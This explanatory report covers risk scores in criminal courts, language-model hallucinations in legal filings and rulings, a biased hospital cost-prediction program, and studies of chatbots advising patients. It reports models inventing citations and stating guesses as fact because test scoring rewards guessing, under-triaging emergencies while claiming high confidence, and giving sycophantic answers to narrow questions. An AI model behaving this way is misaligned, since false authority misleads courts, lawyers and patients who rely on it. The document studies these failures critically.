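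The United States has no general federal law on risk scores in state courts, so the rules vary by state. *Loomis* binds only Wisconsin courts. A 2019 Idaho law goes further for tools used before trial. It opens the tools' data and documents to public inspection, lets defendants review how their own scores were calculated, and stops developers from withholding evidence as a trade secret. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits.

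Courts also control risk evidence through their ordinary rules on expert witnesses. Under the federal rule, an expert's testimony must help the judge or jury. As *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* (2026) explains, a court may exclude testimony about risk if it amounts to common sense, and some commentators have used Dressel and Farid's result to argue that it does. The article disagrees because people tend to assume that somebody who was recently violent will be violent again, though most such people are not, and a valid assessment can correct them. Lin and colleagues' participants similarly overestimated the risk, even after the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare rearrest was in some groups.

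### What engineers can fix

ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated high-risk in Broward County were rearrested, compared with 61.2% of men. By Northpointe's own standard, that a score should mean the same risk for everyone, the county was overstating the danger from women. Northpointe already sold a remedy, a separate test for women, but the county did not use it. Using that test also involves a moral judgment, because it treats men and women with otherwise identical records differently, which is what Loomis objected to.

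Better prediction would also reduce the harm. If the program in the worked example had a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, the false positive rate would fall from 40% to 20% in group A and from 17% to about 9% in group B, halving the gap between the groups. But prediction may not have much room to improve. Stevenson and Doleac built their own model for Virginia, and even under ideal conditions it explained less than 3% of the variation in who offended again.

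Secrecy is easier to remove, because predicting rearrest does not require it, and the success of the two-input formula suggests that a public tool need not be less accurate. An open calculation would let defendants find mistakes and let researchers investigate differences that base rates may not explain. Chouldechova found one such difference among people who were not rearrested. After she adjusted for age, sex, past offences and the seriousness of the charge, Black defendants still had 1.72 times the odds of a medium or high score that white defendants had. Her adjustment may have missed relevant differences, so this does not prove that the program is at fault, but outsiders cannot trace the cause without seeing the formula.

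Predicting arrests is the wrong objective, so a program that did it more accurately would still reproduce any unfairness in policing. Engineers can choose a somewhat better measure or estimate how sensitive the results are to policing, but they cannot recover crimes that nobody recorded. If unequal policing explains part of the difference in base rates, the police would have to fix that part.

Even with perfect records of crime, someone would have to choose between equal error rates and scores that mean the same thing for every group, as long as groups offended at different rates and prediction was imperfect. Someone would also have to decide whether youth should shorten a sentence when it raises the risk of another offence. Companies that sell finished scores have often settled such questions in the design, or left a county official to settle them by choosing a cutoff. Legislators and judges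 could make these choices openly, and could also change what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova notes that some agencies use high scores to decide who gets help in avoiding further crime. An error there may give a person help he did not need, whereas an error at a bail hearing may cause him to lose his job while he waits in jail.

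## Language models in court

Unlike COMPAS, which gives a judge a number, a language model can write a lawyer's argument or draft a judge's ruling. Its best-known fault is hallucination, which means presenting a false statement or an invented source as real. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for relying on decisions that ChatGPT had made up. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes the case as the first high-profile one of its kind, and lawyers were still relying on invented decisions three years later.

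### Why language models invent citations

American lawyers identify a decision by the names of the parties and the place where it appears in print. "908 F.3d 49", for example, means page 49 of volume 908 of the Federal Reporter, third series. Every citation follows this pattern, so a language model learns it easily. But the right page does not follow from the pattern or the names, so the model can give it reliably only if it has learned that particular fact.

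In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) used birthdays to study this kind of fact. They asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of the explanation lies in the first stage of training, when a model learns to produce likely text. Kalai and colleagues compared writing true statements with the easier job of recognising them. Suppose somebody shows a model a mixture of statements, half of them true and half false, and uses the probability it assigns to each statement to sort them. They proved that:

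error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones. It is tiny for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and is usually small after this stage. If a model sorts 10% of the statements wrongly and the two corrections total 2%, at least 18% of what it writes will be false, even if the training text contains no errors.

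How many facts a model gets wrong depends on how often they appear in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to a 1953 paper by I. J. Good, the statistician who later imagined the ultraintelligent machine. When many facts appear only once, many others probably do not appear at all. The same is probably true of court decisions, since thousands of writers discuss the famous ones and hardly anyone mentions the rest.

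Developers then train the model further, and could teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage such admissions, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 30% sure of a citation, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and admitting doubt earns none. They propose deducting points for wrong answers. With a penalty of three points, the same guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, and guessing would score better than "I don't know" only above 75% confidence.

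The first part of this explanation is a proof about models before their later training. The second is an argument from how common tests award points. An experiment in which developers changed the scoring and hallucinations fell would strengthen that argument, but it still explains why a model trained to do well on tests might present a guess as fact. Invented citations are partly plain error, because a model that had learned more court decisions would invent fewer. But if scoring still rewarded guessing, the model would keep guessing about the decisions it had not learned.

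### Search tools and newer models

A model with a search tool can look up decisions instead of relying on what it learned in training. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested several such products made for lawyers and published the results in 2025 as *Hallucination-Free?*. The products hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, while GPT-4 without a legal database did so in 43%. The researchers also counted answers that cited a real decision for something it did not support. Search helps little with that mistake, because the decision exists and only someone who read it would notice the problem.

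Those tests date from 2024, and both the products and their advertising have changed since. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports that most vendors overclaimed about hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

People who cannot pay for legal products often use free chatbots. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than the best earlier models. The newer models also cited more decisions per document, including more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

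At that rate, a brief with 60 citations would contain about four false ones. If each citation carried the same independent risk, about one such brief in 60 would contain no false ones.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could find false citations. They took 1,300 excerpts, most of them from briefs filed before lawyers used language models, and planted errors in them. GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, caught these shares:

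| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| The decision does not exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different decision | 97.1% |
| The decision does not support the claim | 84.0% |
| The quotation is inaccurate | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The last figure is low mainly because free databases often omit the official page numbers. The program also found more than ten real mistakes in the old briefs that their human writers had missed. Software can already catch the most notorious kind of hallucination if it can look up decisions and somebody uses it. It would still miss about one in six misused decisions.

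### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

In December 2024 the toy company Flycatcher sued Affable Avenue and many other sellers for trademark infringement and related wrongs. On 20 June 2025 Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, asked the court to dismiss the claim. Two days later Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed him a list of errors in his brief. At least 13 of the decisions the brief cited did not exist, and eight real ones did not contain the words Feldman had quoted.

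According to *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla's opinion of 5 February 2026, Feldman next asked MacMull to check a new draft, and MacMull refused. Feldman then falsely claimed that he had already told the court about the problem. MacMull told the court himself on 26 June, and Failla ordered Feldman to explain why she should not punish him.

In his explanation, he blamed "sophisticated AI hallucination mechanisms", according to Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation*. He also wrote that he had failed in a sacred trust like that of the scribes in the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal. He attributed a passage to *Mata* that was actually from a law firm's article about the case. Failla concluded that AI had produced this citation as well.

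She warned him that new technology did not excuse him from checking. On 8 August, two weeks before his hearing, he filed a third document, which cited a decision called "Himmelstein v. Comcast" at 908 F.3d 49. That page is part of an opinion upholding a criminal conviction. Feldman had meant a real New York decision with a similar name, which he had cited in an earlier letter.

At the hearing, Judge Failla said that a quarter of the decisions cited in his first brief were invented, and he corrected her, saying it was 14 out of 60. He said he had not had time to visit a bar association library, where he could have used the main commercial databases. Instead he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review, which he suggested had introduced the errors. Failla did not believe him. She added that even if his story were true, he would have broken the rules by citing decisions he had not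 read.

Failla entered a default judgment against Affable, so the company lost without a ruling on its arguments. She called this an extraordinary step and based it mainly on Feldman's pattern of conduct. She did not object to lawyers using AI. On 9 October 2026 she also awarded MacMull $38,877.59 of the $43,086.59 in fees and costs he had requested. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that she reduced the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman worked alone and had limited means.

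Affable suffered most, although nothing in the opinion suggests that it knew how its lawyer worked. A client is legally bound by what its lawyer does. Affable's remedy would presumably be to sue the lawyer for malpractice, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) points out. It may not recover much unless he is insured.

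Feldman had two months between MacMull's email and the hearing, and could have looked up each citation in minutes, but he handed the checking to machines too. The failure was closer to the weak point in Buchanan's proposal, which relied on users being willing to check, than to Wiener's worry about machines too fast for people to correct. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer who did much the same. After a clerk found invented quotations in his draft, he asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it.

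### How many cases are there?

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known list of such cases. On 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184 cases, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. Among the American cases, the company counted 885 from people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Those involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

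*AI Hallucination Cases* does not show how often AI misleads people in court. Charlotin says the list covers decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was unconfirmed. Readers send him cases, so countries where the list is well known may be better represented. The list omits false citations that no one noticed. The number of filings that used AI without a problem is also unknown, so nobody can calculate an error rate.

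Totals vary with the counting method, even for one country. In June 2026, The Straits Times, using a report by the news agency AFP, gave Charlotin's British total as 59. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 in October by including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

The trend is also uncertain. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) counts 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. But Keckley's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters. Both can be true if cases peaked early in the year. The number may have fallen because lawyers became more careful, because the list does not yet include all the recent decisions, or because judges stopped remarking on an error that no longer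 surprises them.

### When judges use the models

A false citation in a ruling already has the court's authority behind it, whereas one in a brief must first get past the other side and the judge. In July 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious mistakes. Neals's opinion, in a securities case, contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of other cases. Wingate's order, which blocked a state law on diversity programmes, named people who had nothing to do with the case.

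Senator Charles Grassley asked both judges for an explanation. In October they replied that their staff had used AI. A law student working for Neals had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and a clerk of Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search service, to help with a draft. Both judges said the rulings had gone out before the usual checks. They corrected them quickly, but only because the parties had lawyers who could recognise the errors.

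Judges' use of AI is no longer rare. In a UNESCO survey published in 2024, 44% of 563 judges, prosecutors, lawyers and other court professionals had used AI tools for work, but only 9% said their organisation had provided guidelines or training. In 2026, researchers at Northwestern University reported that more than 60% of 112 American federal judges used at least one AI tool for work. Most of the judges contacted did not reply, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower. Use can also range from looking up an earlier decision to drafting a new one.

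Official guidance allows judges to use AI but is meant to leave decisions to them. Interim guidance for the US federal courts, issued in July 2025, warns against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and tells users to verify its output. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated that October, accepts AI for tasks such as summarising text but advises against using it for legal analysis or for research the judge cannot check. It also makes judges personally responsible for what they issue. A rule alone was not enough to stop Neals's student, who did something Neals had already prohibited.

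### A language model decides an appeal

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago tested how a language model would decide a case. They reused an experiment in which Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 American federal judges an appeal by a man convicted of war crimes. The judges had 55 minutes to read the case materials and decide.

The experiment had four versions, which varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether an earlier decision, or precedent, supported the conviction. Sympathy for the defendant should have made no legal difference, so a judge who simply followed the law would respond only to the precedent.

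The precedent had no detectable effect on the human judges, but the rate at which they upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Their written reasons discussed the law and did not mention the defendant's character. GPT-4o, given the same materials, followed the precedent, as law students had, and was not noticeably affected by sympathy. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing the model to act more like the judges, but none worked.

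This is some evidence that a model can apply a precedent more consistently than judges do. It comes from a single dispute, a small group of judges and a model from 2024, though Posner and Saran got a similar result from GPT-5 in a later experiment about a car accident. The model also received complete and genuine materials, so it did not have to find the law, which is where hallucinations do the most harm.

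If a judge's job is to apply precedent, GPT-4o came closer to doing it than the judges did. But the model may have left out part of the job if judges should also show mercy or decline to follow a precedent that would cause injustice. Even then, the judges' behaviour is hard to defend, because their reasons did not disclose what seems to have influenced them, so a defendant could not have challenged it on appeal.

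### The case for using them

The backlog of court cases and the shortage of legal help make a strong argument for using language models. Liu and colleagues cite official figures showing 633,000 civil cases pending in American federal courts in 2025. In 2022 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated that low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Someone facing eviction often has to choose between a chatbot and no advice at all, so a good lawyer is the wrong standard for judging the chatbot.

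But people without lawyers are also the least able to catch a language model's mistakes. Feldman could have gone to a library and knew what to look for. A tenant may not know that decisions can be invented, and may find the real ones behind a paywall. Liu and colleagues recommend that courts provide free access to decisions, explain the risk of hallucination in their instructions for people without lawyers, and consider screening documents at filing. In Canada, the free database CanLII already lets anybody check whether most decisions exist. These measures would help more than fines, because fines cannot deter people who do not know that they need to check.

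AI could also lengthen the queues it is supposed to shorten. GSMinfo's *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by The Guardian, cites a warning from Brett Dixon, president of the Law Society of England and Wales. He said commercial AI produces 60 pages of poorly connected text where a lawyer using their own judgment writes three. Each document may help the person who files it, but the court, like the government agency in Großmann's example, has to read them all.

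If many judges relied on the same model, they would disagree less, but a mistake in the model would affect all their courts. Different judges make different mistakes, and an appeal court can compare their decisions. For anyone who accepts Weizenbaum's objection to delegating judgment, neither speed nor consistency would justify letting a model decide a case. His objection has much less force against a tool that finds past decisions for a judge who then reads them.

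### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk when courts, or others acting on their behalf, use them to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. AI used for routine office work, such as removing names from published rulings, is generally not classified as high-risk. The Act's preamble states that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that a human must make the final decision.

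The category also covers AI used to decide who gets into a school or university, mark students' work, assign students to a level of education or monitor exams for cheating. A program like the one at St George's would therefore count as high-risk today.

Companies that supply high-risk systems must assess and reduce the risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act also requires suppliers to help these people stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This requirement cannot make them willing to disagree with the system, but it is aimed at the problem that Feldman's case illustrates.

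These rules would not apply to Feldman even in Europe, because the category covers tools for courts and not a lawyer's own chatbot. The courts' ordinary rules and the legal profession would govern his conduct.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as justice and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, courts and schools can buy these systems without the checks that the Act will require, although data protection and discrimination law still apply.

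## Medicine: a cost prediction used as a measure of need, and chatbots for patients

American hospitals offer extra nursing and appointments to some patients with complicated illnesses, and many use commercial software to choose which patients get them. In 2019 researchers reported that one widely used program ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care, and so passed over Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it selected. By 2026 language models were also advising patients directly. According to Medical Brief, more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about their health. Such models usually identify the right illness when given a full description of a case, but people who consult them often don't end up with the right diagnosis.

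### From the sickest patients to the most expensive ones

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a typical example of the programs that, by industry estimates, score about 200 million Americans a year. They did not name its maker, but press reports identified the company as Optum, part of the insurance group UnitedHealth. At the hospital they studied, patients with scores in the top 3% were automatically put forward for the extra care. If a patient scored lower but still in the top 45%, their own doctor received the score, some background information and a request to consider enrolling them.

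A hospital with few places for extra care wants to give them to the patients who will benefit most. Nobody can observe that benefit beforehand, because it is the difference between a patient's health with the extra care and without it. Hospitals therefore assume that the sickest patients will benefit most. Illness is also hard to express as one number, so the developers trained the program to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year, which insurers record to the dollar. This seems sensible because sicker people generally need more care, which costs money.

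Anna and Ruth are invented patients who both have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and anaemia. Anna lives near the hospital, can take a morning off work and sees a specialist for each condition. Ruth earns an hourly wage, has no car and misses many of her appointments.

| | Anna | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Spending last year | $10,000 | $8,200 |
| Predicted spending next year | $10,000 | $8,200 |
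| Selected, if the cutoff is $9,000 | Yes | No |

Ruth will probably cost less than Anna next year, as predicted, because she will again receive less care. If each additional condition adds about $1,800 to a patient's yearly bills, Ruth would need a fifth illness to get the same score as Anna. A week in hospital with uncontrolled diabetes would also push her spending well past the cutoff, but the extra care is meant to prevent such emergencies.

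### Equal scores, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues had the records and scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The program did not use race, but at the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

A count of diagnoses is itself a proxy, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses. So the researchers also compared laboratory results and blood pressure readings. At the same score, Black patients had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia. If doctors had missed more illnesses in Black patients, the true gap was larger than the gap of one condition in recorded diagnoses.

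A given score corresponded to almost the same spending for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 a year and white patients $34,059. Northpointe had defended COMPAS by arguing that a score meant the same risk for Black and white defendants. This program met that standard for spending but not for illness.

The two measures diverged because Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everybody in the study had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues list other barriers that poverty creates, such as transport, work and child care, as well as discrimination and distrust of the health system.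 They cite an experiment that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

A program that predicted spending more accurately would have reproduced these differences more accurately, so the fault lay in the objective. Missing treatment lowered sick people's costs and made them appear to need less care, much as good treatment had made asthma look harmless in the Pittsburgh records.

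To measure the effect of this gap, the researchers simulated a selection without it. They replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients closest to the cutoff on either side were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a real program would have to predict, so 46.5% shows the size of the bias and is not a forecast of what a repaired program would select.

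### Predicting illness instead

The researchers then trained three programs of their own in the same way, changing only what each had to predict, and tested them on patients whose records they had held back. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each program scored highest:

| What the program predicted | Their share of all spending | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
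|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Spending on emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected, without using race. It also found more of the illness, which is what a hospital choosing patients by need would want. But it predicted spending less accurately, which may help to explain why companies had kept predicting cost. The Society of Actuaries compared ten leading tools by how well they predicted cost, so a company that switched to predicting illness would have done worse in that comparison.

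Hospitals and insurers had a reason to predict cost. They run these schemes partly to save money, and the patients who will cost most may be those on whom they could save most. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that the schemes do not lower spending overall. They increase some costs, such as visits to family doctors, and work mainly by preventing emergencies. Spending on emergencies and hospital stays would therefore have been a better target than total spending even for a hospital that cared only about its budget, so the problem was not only a dispute with patients about whose interests count.

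Doctors could have corrected the program, since the hospital asked them to consider patients who scored below the automatic cutoff but in the top 45%. They corrected it only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, which is not a significant difference, while choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%. The doctors had information about their patients that the program lacked, but they worked from a list the program had already sorted, and eligibility rules also affected who could enrol.

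The study did not compare the program with doctors choosing patients on their own. Doctors might not have done well in that comparison, because the unequal spending came from care that people had given or not given before any program scored the patients.

### What has changed since 2019

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million of its own patient records. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried having the program predict a combination of health and cost, and left the rest of it unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers, who were funded by a health-care foundation, kept working with the company without pay to prepare a better version for later release.

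In October 2019, New York's insurance and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth to demand that it stop using the program unless it could show that the program did not discriminate. A 2024 federal rule required hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health money to make reasonable efforts by May 2025 to find and reduce discrimination caused by the tools they use in patient care. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the tool, which often knows more about its patients than the tool's seller does.

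The problem was easier to fix than the one in COMPAS. A hospital has diagnoses and blood tests as well as bills, so the developers could replace a bad proxy with a better one, whereas nobody has a record of unreported crime. But first someone needed access to the scores, the target and data on the patients' later health, and outside researchers rarely get all three.

### The same models, with and without patients

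Most of the patients affected by the hospital program did not know it existed, whereas people who consult a chatbot choose to do so and decide what to tell it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well such consultations work in a study of 1,298 adults in Britain.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course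 of action and named the conditions behind the choice. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared at each stage:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
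| The model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group did better than all three, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while participants who used them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

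In their summary for the public, Bean and colleagues write that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. The experiment supports this for naming the illness, but not for deciding whether to see a doctor, which matters more to most patients. On that decision, the groups did not differ detectably.

### Where the exchange broke down

Relevant conditions were lost at two stages, in similar numbers. If the model had received the whole scenario, a relevant condition should have come up in about 95 of 100 conversations, but one came up in about 69. Fewer than 35 of 100 participants then put one in their answer.

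The first loss came from what people left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the opening message lacked information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant supplied more of it later. One participant with the symptoms of gallstones, for instance, did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Patients also leave out such details when they see a doctor, but the doctor knows which ones matter and asks for them.

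Two participants had the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, and both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and the model told that person to seek emergency care. It advised the other to lie down in a dark room. Sudden onset is an important clue, so the replies could reasonably differ, but the other symptoms were alarming enough that the model should have asked how the headache started before recommending rest.

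The second loss came after the model had given a useful suggestion. It mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Participants wrote down an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Choosing among the suggestions was the hardest part of the diagnosis, and it was left to the person least able to do it. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

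A chatbot's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) gave 112 written psychiatric cases to 15 chatbots and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer. They rated it high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they classified an emergency as less urgent than it was.

Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress. Any listener might answer only that question, and a sycophantic model is especially likely to. The OpenAI experiments in which bad medical advice made a model behave badly in other fields do not help explain these results, because the models had most of the medical knowledge they needed.

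### Why exams missed it

Developers usually test a model's medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues picked 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models typically reached the human pass mark of 60%. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of the people who used it for that scenario answered correctly.

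The writer of a medical exam question has already chosen the relevant facts, put them in medical language and usually supplied a list of possible answers. If a headache was sudden, the question includes that detail. The exam therefore measures whether somebody can get from a complete description to a diagnosis. It was designed for medical students, who learn to question and examine patients elsewhere and have to pass other assessments of those skills. For chatbots, the score became a proxy for usefulness to patients, although the exam doesn't test how well they talk with patients.

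Replacing the participants with simulated ones did not fix this. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, better than the real participants on both. The simulated patients' results also varied much too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. Scenarios that were easy for simulated patients were only slightly more likely to be easy for people, and for naming conditions the two groups' results were unrelated.

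The participants in the experiment were not ill and received £2.25 for taking part. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or be too frightened to. The scenarios covered common conditions, so the results could differ for rare ones. The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether the people using them will too. Making a model ask more questions seems a more promising remedy than raising its exam score. The funders, including the recruitment company Prolific, a German foundation and the Royal Society, had no role in the design or analysis.

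### Testing ChatGPT Health on emergencies

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Within days, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Mount Sinai medical school in New York tested whether it sent people to the right level of care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports that its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. The figure was reported around the world, and it needs some explanation.

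The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, with and without data such as laboratory results. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether the message contained a remark that might bias the judgment, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This made 16 variants of each version and 960 answers in all. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters, from A for staying at home to D for going to the emergency department immediately. In half of the cases only one letter was right:

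| Right answer | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The last row is based on two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Of the 33 answers that were not urgent enough, 28 were about asthma. When reviewers asked for more emergencies, the researchers added a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, and all 128 of the chatbot's answers about these were right. Across the six emergencies, 33 of 192 answers, or 17%, were therefore not urgent enough. One reviewer also objected, in the journal's peer review file for Ramaswamy and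 colleagues, that 960 answers were not 960 separate tests, since most of the variations hardly affected the result.

The asthma failure remains informative because the chatbot recognised obvious emergencies but did badly with one that was still developing, when advice could make the most difference. The patient had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief, and the carbon dioxide in the blood was raised. Together with the other readings, this meant the patient's breathing might soon fail. The chatbot repeatedly treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, and advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

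Two other results are harder to explain away. Where either of two letters was acceptable, 13.3% of answers changed when a biasing remark was added, such as one from a relative who played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% without one. The researchers also tested seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, in which ChatGPT is supposed to show a notice directing the person to crisis help. The notice appeared in 41 of 224 answers. In one scenario it appeared all 16 times when the message described only symptoms and history, but never when the message also included laboratory values, which have no bearing on the danger.

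OpenAI replied, in a news report reposted by Word & Brown, that it had designed the chatbot for people to ask follow-up questions and give more context, not for a single response to a medical scenario, and that only a limited number of users had access while it worked on safety. Ramaswamy and colleagues did allow only one message and one reply, and they told the chatbot to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. They argued that their tidy descriptions probably made the task easier than real use. Bean's results support this, but in real use a chatbot can also ask for missing information.

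Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much forcing models to answer with a letter affected the results. They could not get ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they used other recent models. In a first study with their own asthma scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department in 25 attempts when it had to give a letter, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

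In a second study they used the original scenarios, and the effect reversed. On the emergencies, six models' answers were not urgent enough 17% of the time in the original format and 50% of the time in free text. All of the free-text answers judged not urgent enough told the patient to get care the same day. The scale has no letter for that, so the graders had to count it as C. Many answers also told patients to go to hospital if a particular sign appeared, which a single letter cannot express.

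Patients cannot judge how risky a chatbot is from a rate that varies between 17% and 50% depending on the format of the answer. Neither study compared the chatbots with what people would otherwise have done, such as searching the web or waiting until morning. Sending people to the doctor unnecessarily can also harm others. ChatGPT Health advised someone with a three-day sore throat to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, and if millions of people followed such advice, those with asthma attacks would wait longer.

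### A second opinion for clinicians in Nairobi

The most favourable evidence comes from a system in which a language model checks clinicians' work and patients never talk to it. Penda Health, which runs round-the-clock clinics in Nairobi, had earlier built decision trees into its patient records. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) explains that these trees could not cope with the variety of situations Penda's clinicians face. MYCIN had been just as narrow, with a few hundred rules about infections.

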